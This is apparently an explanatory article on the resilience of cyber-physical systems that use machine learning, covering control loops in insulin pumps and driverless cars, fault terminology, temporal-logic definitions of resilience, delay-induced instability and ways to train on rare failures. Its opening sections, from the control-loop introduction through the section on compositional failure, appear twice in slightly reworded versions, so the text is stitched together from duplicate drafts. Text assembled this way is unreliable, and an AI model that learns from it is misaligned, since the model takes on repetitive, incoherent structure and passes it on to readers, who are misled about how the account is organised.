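# Resilience of cyber-physical systems that use machine learning, in autonomous transport and medical devices

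## Control loops, learned components and the meaning of resilience

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, insulin pumps and power grids. A bug in that software can turn a steering wheel or deliver a dose of a drug. Engineers have long built these systems around control rules they could write down and analyse. The systems increasingly also include learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images.

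Resilience is a cyber-physical system's ability to keep or recover its safety-critical functions when something goes wrong, which is called a *perturbation*. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) divides perturbations into natural failures of hardware and software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the physical world or from people. It also counts missed deadlines as failures, alongside crashes and freezes. Deadlines matter because even a correct braking command is of little use if it arrives after the impact.

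### The loop

Sensors measure the physical process, an estimator works out from the measurements what state the process is in, a controller chooses a command, and actuators (motors, brakes, a pump) carry it out. The process changes, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", writes the loop as three equations:

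x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

Here k counts time steps. In an insulin pump, x is the true state of the body, which includes the glucose in the blood and the insulin still active there. The command u is the amount of insulin to deliver, w is an outside disturbance such as a meal, and f is the physiology that determines the next state from x, u and w. The sensor h produces a reading y, and v is the noise in that reading. The controller π does not receive x directly. It uses x̂, an estimate of x that the software computes from past readings and commands, and r, a target such as a glucose level of 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Many of the problems in this subject arise because x̂ differs from x.

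*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim et al., 2026), a survey of resilience in these systems, divides a driverless car into perception, planning and control. Perception turns the output of depth sensors, such as stereo cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), into a model of the surroundings that the car updates as it moves. Planning works out a route for the trip, a manoeuvre for the next few seconds and a reaction for the next fraction of a second. Control converts the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking every few milliseconds. In the equations, perception produces x̂, planning produces r, and control is π. According to Bulusu, machine learning is used mainly in perception and high-level planning, so a typical learned component in a car sits between the sensors and the controller, which has no other source of information about the road.

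An automated insulin pump has a simpler loop, made up of a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and the pump. A learned component can forecast glucose over the next half hour, which makes it part of the estimator, or it can choose the dose itself, which makes it the policy π. The choice matters for safety because a bad forecast still passes through a dosing rule, which a designer can limit, whereas a badly chosen dose goes straight to the body unless another part of the system stops it.

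### Faults, errors, failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines terms for how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose moisture creeps into a glucose sensor. The moisture is the fault. If the sensor's circuits then hold a value of 140 mg/dL while the wearer's glucose is 75, that value is an error, and the sensor fails once it transmits the value. The bad reading is in turn a fault for the dosing software and causes another error, a wrong estimate. The pump as a whole fails only when it delivers insulin that the wearer should not have had. Many errors never cause a failure, because the software overwrites the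 wrong value before anything uses it. A fault can also lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

Bulusu defines the terms more narrowly, with a fault as any deviation in a signal and an error as the resulting deviation in the estimated state. The older definitions suit learned components better because they also cover a fault that has not yet disturbed any signal. For example, a gap in the training data exists from the end of training but has no effect until the machine meets the missing situation.

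Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. Dependability means avoiding failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. In 2004 the group still listed resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance. Laprie, a member of the group, later separated the two in his slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, where he defined resilience as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes, including unforeseen ones such as new types of threat.

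An insulin pump that runs for five years without a failure is reliable. If it also doses correctly despite the sensor noise and lost radio messages that its designers planned for, it is robust. Its resilience shows only when something happens that nobody planned for. In one respect, less is then required of the pump, because it need not keep dosing well. In their 2026 survey, Bagchi and colleagues call for "just good enough" recovery, which preserves the safety-critical function and allows other functions to be lost. For an insulin pump, the safety-critical function is to avoid driving glucose dangerously low.

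### One perturbation, followed through the loop

A gyroscope measures how fast a drone is rotating, and the flight software depends on it to keep the drone level. The gyroscopes in small drones are chips with a tiny moving structure inside, and sound of the right pitch can shake that structure. In *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* (2015), Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 kinds of gyroscope and found that sound could disturb seven of them, making their readings scatter dozens of times more widely than normal.

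The sound corrupts the reading, y, by adding rotation that is not happening. The estimator has no basis for rejecting the reading, so it computes a false x̂. The controller then commands the motors to correct the nonexistent rotation, and f turns that correction into real rotation, which tips the drone. The gyroscope measures this real motion with the false signal still added, so the next command is based on worse information than the last. Everything downstream of the gyroscope has worked as designed. In the experiment, one of two target drones lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Both drones had vulnerable gyroscopes, so a vulnerable gyroscope alone did not determine whether a drone crashed. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later addressed how to restore the corrupted readings.

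Faults can also develop gradually, without an attacker. As a glucose sensor ages, for example, its readings may drift upward a little each day. The pump then delivers too much insulin, and the wearer's true glucose level falls. Bulusu observes that such a slow bias can go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

In a third kind of case, no hardware is at fault. For example, a car's perception network trained on images of dry roads may misplace the edge of the lane in heavy snow. The camera still captures the street accurately, so a check on it would find nothing wrong. The network errs because the new images differ from its training images, a difference called distribution shift. Bulusu notes that classical robust control, which designs controllers to tolerate bounded uncertainty in their models, does not address distribution shift.

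To compare such cases, Bulusu classifies each perturbation by origin, layer and effect. The origin is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic", his term for a divergence between the software's picture of the machine and the machine itself. The layer is where the perturbation first appears: the physical process, the sensors, the estimator, the controller, the firmware (the low-level software on the chips) or the network. The effect is corrupted values, disrupted timing or a model that no longer matches reality.

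| Perturbation | Origin | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound disturbs a drone's gyroscope | Adversarial | Sensors | Value corruption |
| A glucose sensor drifts with age | Unintentional | Sensors | Value corruption |
| A drone takes on a heavy payload and keeps its old control settings | Control-semantic | Controller | Model mismatch |
| An attacker delays messages between components | Adversarial | Network | Timing |
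| A perception network meets snow for the first time | Control-semantic | Estimator | Model mismatch |

Bulusu himself classifies the gyroscope, payload and delayed-message examples. The glucose sensor and the perception network are classified here using his definitions, and the network fits only loosely because nobody wrote down a model of the road that could stop matching it. Bulusu's own classifications are not fully consistent either, since he puts MAYDAY, a tool that traces drone crashes to their causes, under control-semantic origin in one place and under unintentional origin in another.

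The scheme is still useful for showing what a defence covers. Three origins, six layers and three effects make 54 combinations, and a given defence protects against only a few of them. A controller that tolerates noise may still fail when signals are delayed, and a monitor that guards the firmware does not protect against false signals from outside. Bulusu finds the most research on attacks that corrupt sensor values, and little on timing or on models that slowly go out of date. He also holds that mismatches between model and machine often account for a large portion of failures in the field. He gives no count, so this is best read as an informed judgement from a single-author preprint.

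### Resilience as a formula

Words like "quickly" and "safely" are too loose for a computer to check. Engineers therefore write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities behave over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, for example "glucose is at least 70 mg/dL". Larger statements combine these with "not", "and" and "until", and from "until" come two further operators: G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". Each operator can carry a time window. The requirement that insulin delivery must stop within 5 minutes whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL becomes, with time in minutes:

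G( glucose < 70 → F[0,5] (delivery = 0) )

Writing it down exposes a hole. The formula demands that delivery be zero at some moment in the 5 minutes, and nothing more. A pump that delivers a small pulse every other minute is at zero in between, so it satisfies the formula without ever suspending. The designer who meant "stops and stays off for half an hour" has to add that:

G( glucose < 70 → F[0,5] G[0,30] (delivery = 0) )

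The logic also gives a score, called robustness, for by how much a recorded signal meets or misses a requirement. For "glucose is always at least 70", the score is the lowest reading minus 70, so a day whose lowest reading is 82 scores 12 and a day that dips to 64 scores −6. The score doesn't reflect how long a dip lasts. A dip to 64 scores −6 whether it lasts five minutes or three hours, although the difference matters for judging recovery.

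Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a definition that measures time instead. They start from a car that has to keep to its lane. A plain safety requirement, "always in the lane", is too strict, because a crowding neighbour or a gust may force the car briefly over the line. What the designer wants then is a prompt return and a long stay. For any requirement φ, a recovery limit α and a durability period β, they define resilience as:

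R = (not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

U is the "until" operator. The formula holds if the violation of φ ends within time α (recoverability) and φ then stays true for at least time β (durability).

For illustration, let φ be "glucose is at least 70", with a recovery limit α of 30 minutes and a durability period β of 120 minutes. If glucose starts low, returns to at least 70 after 20 minutes, and stays there for 90 minutes before falling again, the definition gives the pair of scores (10, −30). The first score is the recovery limit minus the actual recovery time, 30 − 20 = 10, and is positive because glucose recovered in time. The second is the time that φ held minus the durability period, 90 − 120 = −30, and is negative because the recovery did not last long enough.

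Pairs are harder to rank than single numbers. A second pump that takes 35 minutes to recover and then holds for 200 scores (−5, 80), and neither pump beats the other on both scores. Chen and colleagues treat such pairs as tied and keep both. But they rank any pair with two positive scores above any pair with a negative one, so even (1, 1) ranks above (−5, 80). The follow-up paper *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) relies on this ordering to pick the most resilient control strategy among several candidates.

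The "until" requires the first recovery to last. An alternative pattern, known as stability, requires only that φ become true at some point within α and then hold for β. Suppose that glucose recovers after 10 minutes, falls again 3 minutes later, and makes a lasting recovery at minute 25. This satisfies stability because of the second recovery, but it fails the resilience formula because the first one did not last. To cover every episode in a day, the designer puts "always" in front of R, and the score then reflects the worst episode.

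The formula does not refer to the cause of a violation, so it can cover unforeseen perturbations, but it has two limits. First, it permits any violation shorter than α, so φ cannot be "no collision", because a vehicle cannot recover from a collision. The designer has to choose a φ that is violated earlier and with milder consequences, such as staying in the lane, and state the collision requirement as a separate safety property. Second, the formula evaluates one recorded or simulated trajectory at a time. A good score shows that the system recovered on that occasion, and how far the result applies to other occasions depends on which perturbations the testers tried. Chen and colleagues applied the definition to package-delivering drones and flocks of vehicles, but not to medical devices.

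### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Bagchi and colleagues start their 2026 survey from the premise that resilience belongs to the system as a whole and cannot be secured component by component. They do not test this premise by experiment. The argument for it is based on how failures happen. In a typical failure described by Bulusu, a controller is provably stable at the sampling rate its designer assumed, but an operating system task overruns and measurements arrive later than that rate requires.

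A simple calculation shows that a delay of one step can make a control loop unstable. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let the controller correct by 1.2 times the measured distance at each step, so that x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2·x(k). A car that starts 1 metre off centre moves to −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008, and settles. If every measurement arrives one step late, the rule becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2·x(k−1). The same car then moves to −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 metres, and its swings grow by roughly a tenth per step. Neither the controller nor the task that delayed the measurements contains a bug in the usual sense. The controller's designer assumed fresh measurements, and the task's author did not know about that assumption.

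Context can also make a sound action harmful. Bagchi and colleagues draw on a tradition in safety engineering that attributes accidents to control actions issued in the wrong circumstances. Two units of insulin may be the right dose before a meal but dangerous if the wearer has just injected by hand. The dosing software cannot distinguish these situations from the glucose reading alone, and if tested by itself, it would pass in both.

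The thesis raises the question of where the system ends. In a connected road network, some of a car's perception may run in roadside units or other vehicles. For medical systems, Bagchi and colleagues include the whole population served and measure success by the average outcome across a community. That makes sense for a health authority, but the average can improve while one wearer's pump fails, and for that wearer the relevant system is the sensor, the software, the pump and the person. A claim of resilience therefore means little unless it specifies what the system includes.

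Within a boundary, the survey's main tool for joining parts safely is the assume-guarantee contract. Each contract specifies what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if those assumptions hold. Engineers then check that every assumption matches another component's guarantee. In the lane example, the controller's contract would guarantee stability only if measurements arrive without delay, so engineers would find the mismatch at design time.

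## Control loops, learned components and the meaning of resilience

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include driverless cars, delivery drones, insulin pumps and power grids. A bug in the software can turn a steering wheel or deliver a dose of a drug. Engineers have long built these systems around control rules they could write down and analyse. Increasingly, the systems also include learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as a neural network that picks out pedestrians in camera images.

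Resilience is the ability of such a system to keep or recover its safety-critical functions when something goes wrong. Anything that goes wrong is called a *perturbation*. *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) divides perturbations into natural failures of hardware and software, deliberate attacks, and unexpected inputs from the physical world or from people. It counts missed deadlines as failures, alongside crashes and freezes; a correct braking command that arrives late, for example, may not prevent a collision.

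### The loop

Sensors measure the physical process, an estimator works out from the measurements what state the process is in, a controller chooses a command, and actuators (motors, brakes, a pump) carry it out. The process changes, the sensors measure it again, and the cycle repeats. Bulusu (2025), in *SoK*, a survey whose title is short for "systematization of knowledge", writes the loop as three equations:

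x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k))

y(k) = h(x(k), v(k))

u(k) = π(x̂(k), r(k))

Here k counts time steps. In an insulin pump, x is the true state of the body, meaning the glucose in the blood and the insulin still active there. The command u is the amount of insulin to deliver, w is an outside disturbance such as a meal, and f is the physiology that determines the next state from x, u and w. The sensor h produces a reading y, and v is the noise in that reading. The controller π has no access to x. It uses x̂, an estimate that the software computes from past readings and commands, and r, a target such as a glucose level of 110 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Many of the problems in this subject arise because x̂ differs from x.

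*Digital Guardians* (Bagchi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a survey of resilience in these systems, divides a driverless car into perception, planning and control. Perception uses depth sensors, such as stereo cameras or lidar (which measures distance with laser light), to build a model of the surroundings and update it as the car moves. Planning works out a route for the trip, a manoeuvre for the next few seconds and a reaction for the next fraction of a second. Control converts the planned path into steering, acceleration and braking every few milliseconds. In the equations, perception produces x̂, planning produces r, and control is π. According to Bulusu, machine learning enters mainly through perception and high-level planning, so a typical learned component in a car stands between the sensors and the controller, which has no other source of information about the road.

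An automated insulin pump has a simpler loop, consisting of a glucose sensor, a dosing algorithm and the pump. A learned component can forecast glucose levels over the next half hour, as part of the estimator, or choose the dose itself, as the policy π. A bad forecast still passes through a dosing rule, on which a designer can put limits, but a badly chosen dose reaches the body unless another part of the system stops it.

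### Faults, errors, failures

In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues defined terms for how systems go wrong. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

Suppose moisture gets into a glucose sensor. The moisture is a fault. If the sensor's circuits then hold a value of 140 mg/dL while the wearer's glucose is 75 mg/dL, that value is an error, and the sensor fails when it transmits it. The bad reading is a fault for the dosing software and causes another error, a wrong estimate. The pump as a whole fails only when it delivers insulin that the wearer should not have received. Many errors never cause a failure because the software overwrites the wrong value before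 anything uses it. A fault can also lie dormant for years until some input activates it.

Bulusu uses the words more narrowly, defining a fault as any deviation in a signal and an error as the resulting deviation in the estimated state. The older definitions suit learned components better because they also cover a fault that has not yet disturbed any signal. For example, a gap in the training data is present once training ends but has no effect until the machine encounters a situation the data did not cover.

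Avizienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, and robustness as dependability with respect to external faults. A dependable system avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. In 2004 the group listed resilience as a synonym for fault tolerance. Laprie, one of its members, later separated the two in his slides *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, where he defines resilience as the persistence of dependability when a system faces changes, including unforeseen ones such as new types of threat.

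An insulin pump is reliable if it runs for five years without a failure. It is robust if it also doses correctly despite the sensor noise and lost radio messages that its designers planned for. Its resilience shows only when something happens that nobody planned for. In one respect this demands less, because the pump need not keep dosing well. In their 2026 survey, Bagchi and colleagues call for "just good enough" recovery, which preserves the safety-critical function but not necessarily the others. For an insulin pump, that function is to avoid driving glucose dangerously low.

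### One perturbation, followed through the loop

A gyroscope measures how fast a drone is rotating, and the flight software depends on it to keep the drone level. The gyroscopes in small drones are chips containing a tiny moving structure that some sounds can shake. In 2015 Son, Shin and colleagues tested 15 kinds of gyroscope and found seven that sound could disturb (*Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors*). The readings of those seven varied dozens of times more widely than normal.

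The sound corrupts the reading y, which now includes rotation that is not happening. The estimator has no basis for rejecting it and computes a false x̂. The controller then commands the motors to correct this nonexistent rotation, f turns the command into real rotation, and the drone tips. The sensor measures this true motion with the false signal still added, so the next command also relies on a false estimate. Everything downstream of the gyroscope has worked as designed. In the experiment, one of two target drones lost control and crashed in all 20 trials. Both drones carried vulnerable gyroscopes, so a vulnerable gyroscope alone did not determine whether a drone crashed. *Un-Rocking Drones* (Jeong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) later addressed how to restore the corrupted readings.

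Sensor drift is an ordinary fault that develops gradually, without an attacker. As a glucose sensor ages, for example, its readings may rise slightly each day. The pump then delivers more insulin than the wearer needs, and their actual glucose level falls. Bulusu observes that such a slow bias can go unnoticed until the controller reaches its limits or starts to oscillate.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a component was trained on and the data it receives in use, can cause errors even when the hardware works. For example, a car's perception network trained on images of dry roads may misplace the edge of the lane in heavy snow. The camera still records the street accurately, so a check on it would find nothing wrong. Bulusu notes that classical robust control, which designs controllers to tolerate bounded uncertainty in their models, does not address this problem.

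To compare such cases, Bulusu classifies each perturbation by its origin, the layer where it first appears, and its effect. The origin is unintentional, adversarial or "control-semantic", his term for a divergence between the software's representation of the machine and the machine itself. The layer is the physical process, the sensors, the estimator, the controller, the firmware (the low-level software on the chips) or the network. The effect is corrupted values, disrupted timing or a model that does not match reality.

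| Perturbation | Origin | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound disturbs a drone's gyroscope | Adversarial | Sensors | Value corruption |
| A glucose sensor drifts with age | Unintentional | Sensors | Value corruption |
| A drone takes on a heavy payload and keeps its old control settings | Control-semantic | Controller | Model mismatch |
| An attacker delays messages between components | Adversarial | Network | Timing |
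| A perception network meets snow for the first time | Control-semantic | Estimator | Model mismatch |

Bulusu himself classifies the gyroscope, the payload and the delayed messages. The glucose sensor and the perception network are classified here using his definitions. The network fits only loosely, because nobody wrote down a model of the road that could later stop matching it. Bulusu also classifies MAYDAY, a tool that traces drone crashes to their causes, inconsistently, under control-semantic origin in one place and unintentional origin in another.

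The scheme is still useful for showing what a defence covers. Three origins, six layers and three effects make 54 combinations, and a given defence covers only a few of them. A controller that tolerates noise may still fail when signals are delayed, and a monitor that guards the firmware does not protect against false signals from outside. Bulusu finds the most research on attacks that corrupt sensor values, and little on timing or on models that slowly go out of date. He also holds that mismatches between model and machine often account for a large portion of failures in the field. He gives no count for this, so it is an informed judgement from a single-author preprint.

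### Resilience as a formula

Words like "quickly" and "safely" are too loose for a computer to check. Engineers therefore write requirements in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities behave over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, for example "glucose is at least 70 mg/dL". Larger statements combine these with "not", "and" and "until", and from "until" come two further operators: G, for "always", and F, for "eventually". Each operator can carry a time window. The requirement that insulin delivery must stop within 5 minutes whenever glucose is below 70 mg/dL becomes, with time in minutes:

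G( glucose < 70 → F[0,5] (delivery = 0) )

Writing it down exposes a hole. The formula requires delivery to be zero at some moment in the 5 minutes, and nothing more. A pump that delivers a small pulse every other minute is at zero in between, so it satisfies the formula without ever suspending. The designer who meant "stops and stays off for half an hour" has to add that:

G( glucose < 70 → F[0,5] G[0,30] (delivery = 0) )

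The logic also gives a score, called robustness, for how much a recorded signal meets or violates a requirement. For "glucose is always at least 70", the score is the lowest reading minus 70, so a day whose lowest reading is 82 scores 12 and a day that dips to 64 scores −6. The score measures the depth of a dip but not its duration, so a dip to 64 scores −6 whether it lasts five minutes or three hours, even though that difference matters when assessing recovery.

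Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposed a definition that measures time instead. They start from a car that has to keep to its lane. A plain safety requirement, "always in the lane", is too strict, because a crowding neighbour may force the car briefly over the line. What the designer wants then is a prompt return and a long stay. For any requirement φ, a recovery limit α and a durability period β, they define resilience as:

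R = (not φ) U[0,α] G[0,β) φ

The letter U is the "until" operator. The formula holds if the violation of φ ends within time α (recoverability) and φ then stays true for at least time β (durability).

As an illustration, let φ be "glucose is at least 70", the recovery limit α be 30 minutes and the durability period β be 120 minutes. Suppose glucose starts below 70, returns to at least 70 after 20 minutes, and stays there for 90 minutes before falling below 70 again. The definition gives two scores. The first is the recovery limit minus the actual recovery time, 30 − 20 = 10. The second is the time that φ held minus the durability period, 90 − 120 = −30. The pair (10, −30) means that the system recovered in time but did not stay recovered for long enough.

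Pairs are harder to rank than single numbers. A second pump takes 35 minutes to recover and then holds for 200 minutes, which gives it a score of (−5, 80), and neither pump beats the other on both counts. Chen and colleagues treat this as a tie and keep both pairs. However, they rank any pair with two positive scores above any pair with a negative one, so (1, 1), which barely passes, ranks above (−5, 80). The follow-up paper *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) uses this kind of comparison to search for the most resilient control strategy.

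Because the resilience formula uses "until", it counts only the first recovery, which must last for β. An alternative pattern, known as stability, requires that φ become true at some point within α and then hold for β. Suppose that glucose recovers after 10 minutes, falls again 3 minutes later, and recovers at minute 25, this time for at least β. This meets the stability requirement because of the later recovery, but it violates the resilience formula because the first recovery did not last. To cover every episode in a day, the designer puts "always" in front of R, and the score then reflects the worst episode.

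The formula does not refer to the cause of a violation, so it can cover unforeseen perturbations. However, it permits any violation shorter than α, so φ cannot be "no collision", since a system cannot recover from a collision. The designer has to choose a requirement whose violation comes earlier and is less serious, such as staying in the lane, and state the collision requirement separately as an ordinary safety property. The formula also evaluates only one recorded or simulated trajectory at a time. A good score shows that the system recovered on that occasion, and how well it predicts recovery on other occasions depends on which perturbations the testers tried. Chen and colleagues tested the definition on package-delivering drones and flocking agents, but not on a medical device.

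### Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

Bagchi and colleagues base their 2026 survey on the premise that resilience belongs to the whole system, so engineers cannot secure it one component at a time. They do not test this premise by experiment. The case for it rests on how failures happen. In a typical failure that Bulusu describes, a controller is provably stable at the sampling rate its designer assumed, but an overrunning operating-system task delays the loop beyond what the proof allows.

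A delay of one time step can make a stable control loop unstable, as a simplified example shows. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane in metres, and let the controller correct by 1.2 times the measured distance at each step, so that x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2·x(k). A car that starts 1 metre off centre moves to −0.2, then 0.04, then −0.008, and settles. If every measurement arrives one step late, the rule becomes x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.2·x(k−1). The same car then moves to −0.2, −1.4, −1.16, 0.52 and 1.91 metres, and its swings grow by roughly a tenth per step. The controller still works as designed, and the task that supplies the measurements still computes them correctly. The loop fails because the controller's designer assumed fresh measurements and the task's author did not know about that assumption.

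Context can also make a sound action harmful. Bagchi and colleagues draw on a tradition in safety engineering that traces accidents to control actions issued in the wrong circumstances. An insulin dose that is appropriate before a meal may be dangerous if the wearer has just injected insulin by hand. Dosing software that has only the glucose reading cannot distinguish these situations, and a tester who examined the software by itself would see the same reasonable dose in both.

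The thesis raises the question of where the system ends, and a claim of resilience means little without an answer. In a connected road network, some of a car's perception may run in roadside units or in other vehicles. For medical systems, Bagchi and colleagues extend the system to include a whole community and measure success by the community's average outcome. That makes sense for a health authority, but the average can improve while one wearer's pump fails. For that wearer, the relevant system is the sensor, the software, the pump and the person.

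Within a boundary, engineers can join parts using what Bagchi and colleagues call assume-guarantee contracts. Each contract states what a component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs if that assumption holds. The engineers then check that something else in the system guarantees whatever the component assumes. In the lane example, the controller's contract would guarantee stability provided that measurements arrive without delay, and the check would show that no other component guarantees that they will. The team behind the Vehicle System Manager of NASA's Lunar Gateway, a planned space station, uses such contracts to write requirements, verify the design and build monitors that run during the mission.

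A contract covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down, and the assumptions behind learned components are hard to write down. A perception network's most important assumption is that the scene in front of it resembles the scenes it was trained on, but no one has a precise definition of "resembles" to put in the contract. Software that flags unfamiliar inputs offers a partial check, though Bagchi and colleagues warned in their earlier paper that an attacker could construct inputs that evade it.

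## Learning when failure data are scarce

Machine learning works best with many labelled examples of what a component has to recognise, but physical systems supply very few examples of dangerous situations. Bagchi and colleagues observe in their 2026 survey that data from these systems are expensive to collect and label, that few of the data record failures, and that records of catastrophes barely exist. Failures also become rarer as cars and pumps improve, which accounts for part of the scarcity. Nobody can create the missing data by deliberately crashing cars into pedestrians or lowering a patient's glucose to a dangerous level.

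Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, estimate that a driverless car as safe as a human driver would travel about 100 million miles per fatal crash on average. They also estimate that ordinary driving situations outnumber safety-critical ones by up to a million to one. Most research on imbalanced image datasets deals with ratios of about a hundred to one.

If one situation in a million is dangerous, a component that always reports "no danger" is right 99.9999% of the time but never detects a danger. A detector that catches 99% of dangerous situations and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones would raise about 10,000 false alarms for each real danger, too many for a car to brake at every one.

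Imbalance also interferes with training. At each step, the training software takes a batch of examples, computes how the network's parameters should change to improve the result on each one (the gradient), and applies the average change. If one example in a million is critical and each batch has 1,000 examples, about 999 out of every 1,000 batches contain no critical examples.

Liu and Feng express the problem as a theorem. Let X be one example's contribution to the gradient, ρ the share of critical examples, and 1_B a marker that equals 1 for a critical example and 0 for any other. They assume that ordinary examples contribute nothing on average, and that the typical size of X² is the same for critical and ordinary examples. Setting the ordinary contributions to zero then leaves the average gradient unchanged but removes most of its noise:

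Var(X) ≥ (1/ρ) · Var(X · 1_B)

When ρ is one in a million, the ordinary examples increase the variance by a factor of at least a million. The theorem assumes that these examples contribute nothing, which is a strong assumption because a network also learns to stay in its lane from ordinary driving. Still, the theorem explains why recording more everyday traffic is a slow remedy.

### Synthetic failures and real near-failures

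Developers can generate the missing examples. *M4World* (2026) describes a model that generates driving scenes, and a test of it on trucks hauling trees, which an ordinary perception network nearly always missed. The developers adapted the model using a few real clips of such trucks, then added 500 synthetic clips to 50,000 real ones. The network's detection rate for these trucks rose from 1.0% to 69.7%, while its precision score on regular objects went from 66.7% to 66.8%. The test contained 99 labelled boxes around trucks, of which the network detected 1 before the change and 69 after.

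*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns dashcam video into multi-camera training data for driving models. Plenty of dashcam video shows work zones or animals on the road, but it comes from a single forward camera, and driving models use several. The software keeps the real front view and generates the others. The team fine-tuned a driving model called Alpamayo R1 on the resulting data and tested it on 53 rare events in a simulator, so the scores depend on how well the simulator imitates a real road. The average driving score rose from 0.534 to 0.748, and the collision rate fell from 58.8% to zero. Fine-tuning on real multi-camera recordings gave a driving score of 0.764.

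Much of this gain may have little to do with the generated views. Fine-tuning on 10,000 randomly chosen drives appears to be enough to raise the score to 0.716 and cut collisions to 11.1%. If so, the synthetic rare events account for the last 0.032 points and the rest of the drop in collisions.

The method failed when the source recordings did not match the target situations. Adding clips generated from Waymo's front-camera recordings raised the score for cyclists from 0.662 to 0.689, but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699, and collisions returned there in 12.5% of cases. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a shortage, in Waymo's data, of intersections where people or cones direct the traffic. The generated scenes may also be faulty. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026), a survey, warns that steering a generator towards dangerous scenes can produce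 scenes that could not happen, or many variations on a few kinds of crash. It adds that the field has no standard way to measure realism or coverage.

Near-failures are real events and far more common than catastrophes. Liu and Feng cite a 2021 figure from California of about one disengagement (an interruption of automated driving) per 50,000 miles, or 2,000 per 100 million miles, though many of these were probably harmless. They also argue that crashes alone make a poor training set, because training to lower the crash rate has to compare what led to a crash with what avoided one, and so needs near-misses too. They would also cut uneventful driving from each crash recording, because it carries no information about the crash.

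The argument is mathematical, with no experiment to support it, and developers must decide for themselves what counts as a near-miss. For an insulin pump, a dip in blood glucose to 72 mg/dL that corrected itself might be a near-miss or normal variation. The definition has to be strict enough to exclude ordinary data but loose enough to leave sufficient examples. Near-misses also cover only the hazards that a machine can escape, so they provide no data on a fault that always ends in a crash.

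### Knowledge that does not come from failures

A designer can also build in what physics or physiology already establishes. Consider a network that forecasts glucose. In its training records, large insulin doses and high glucose occur together, because people take insulin when their glucose is high. From these data alone, the network could come to forecast a rise after every dose. The designer can discourage this by training it to minimise

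prediction error + λ · (amount by which the forecast breaks the known rule)

where λ sets how heavily a breach counts. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, call this approach physics-informed AI, and note that learning from data alone does not guarantee physically consistent results.

*OpenLongTail* applies knowledge of motion after the network has run instead of during training. Before it can generate side views, the software has to work out from the front video how the car moved. A learned model estimates the camera's position frame by frame, but these estimates jitter in ways a car could not. Liu and colleagues correct them with a Kalman filter and a smoother, algorithms that combine noisy measurements with a model of motion. Over 218 clips, the average jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) fell from 4,737 to 284 on the paper's scale.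 This removed impossible movements, but the error in absolute position stayed at 2.212, so the path was no closer to the true one.

Such knowledge can also be wrong for a particular case. Emergency braking involves real, sharp changes in acceleration that are worth learning from, and a smoother tuned to everyday driving could remove them from the data. Equations that describe an average body may not fit the person wearing a pump.

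Pre-trained models supply another kind of prior knowledge. A foundation model has already learned from a very large and general body of data, so a developer may need few examples to fit it to a new machine. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does this without changing the original parameters. Where the model multiplies its input by a matrix W of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B (1,000 × 8) and A (8 × 1,000):

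W′ = W + BA

Training adjusts only A and B, which together hold 16,000 numbers, compared with a million in W. Bagchi and colleagues compare such an adapter to a software patch.

Liu and colleagues used LoRA adapters and added modules for camera geometry to make a general video generator with 1.3 billion parameters produce side and rear views. On 218 clips from unseen scenes, its views scored 82.4 for consistency with one another, where 100 is ideal, while the best of four existing systems scored 18.9. The comparison does not separate the effect of the adapters from that of the geometry modules. Although the adapters are small, training still used more than 200,000 clips and took about 96 hours on 32 processors.

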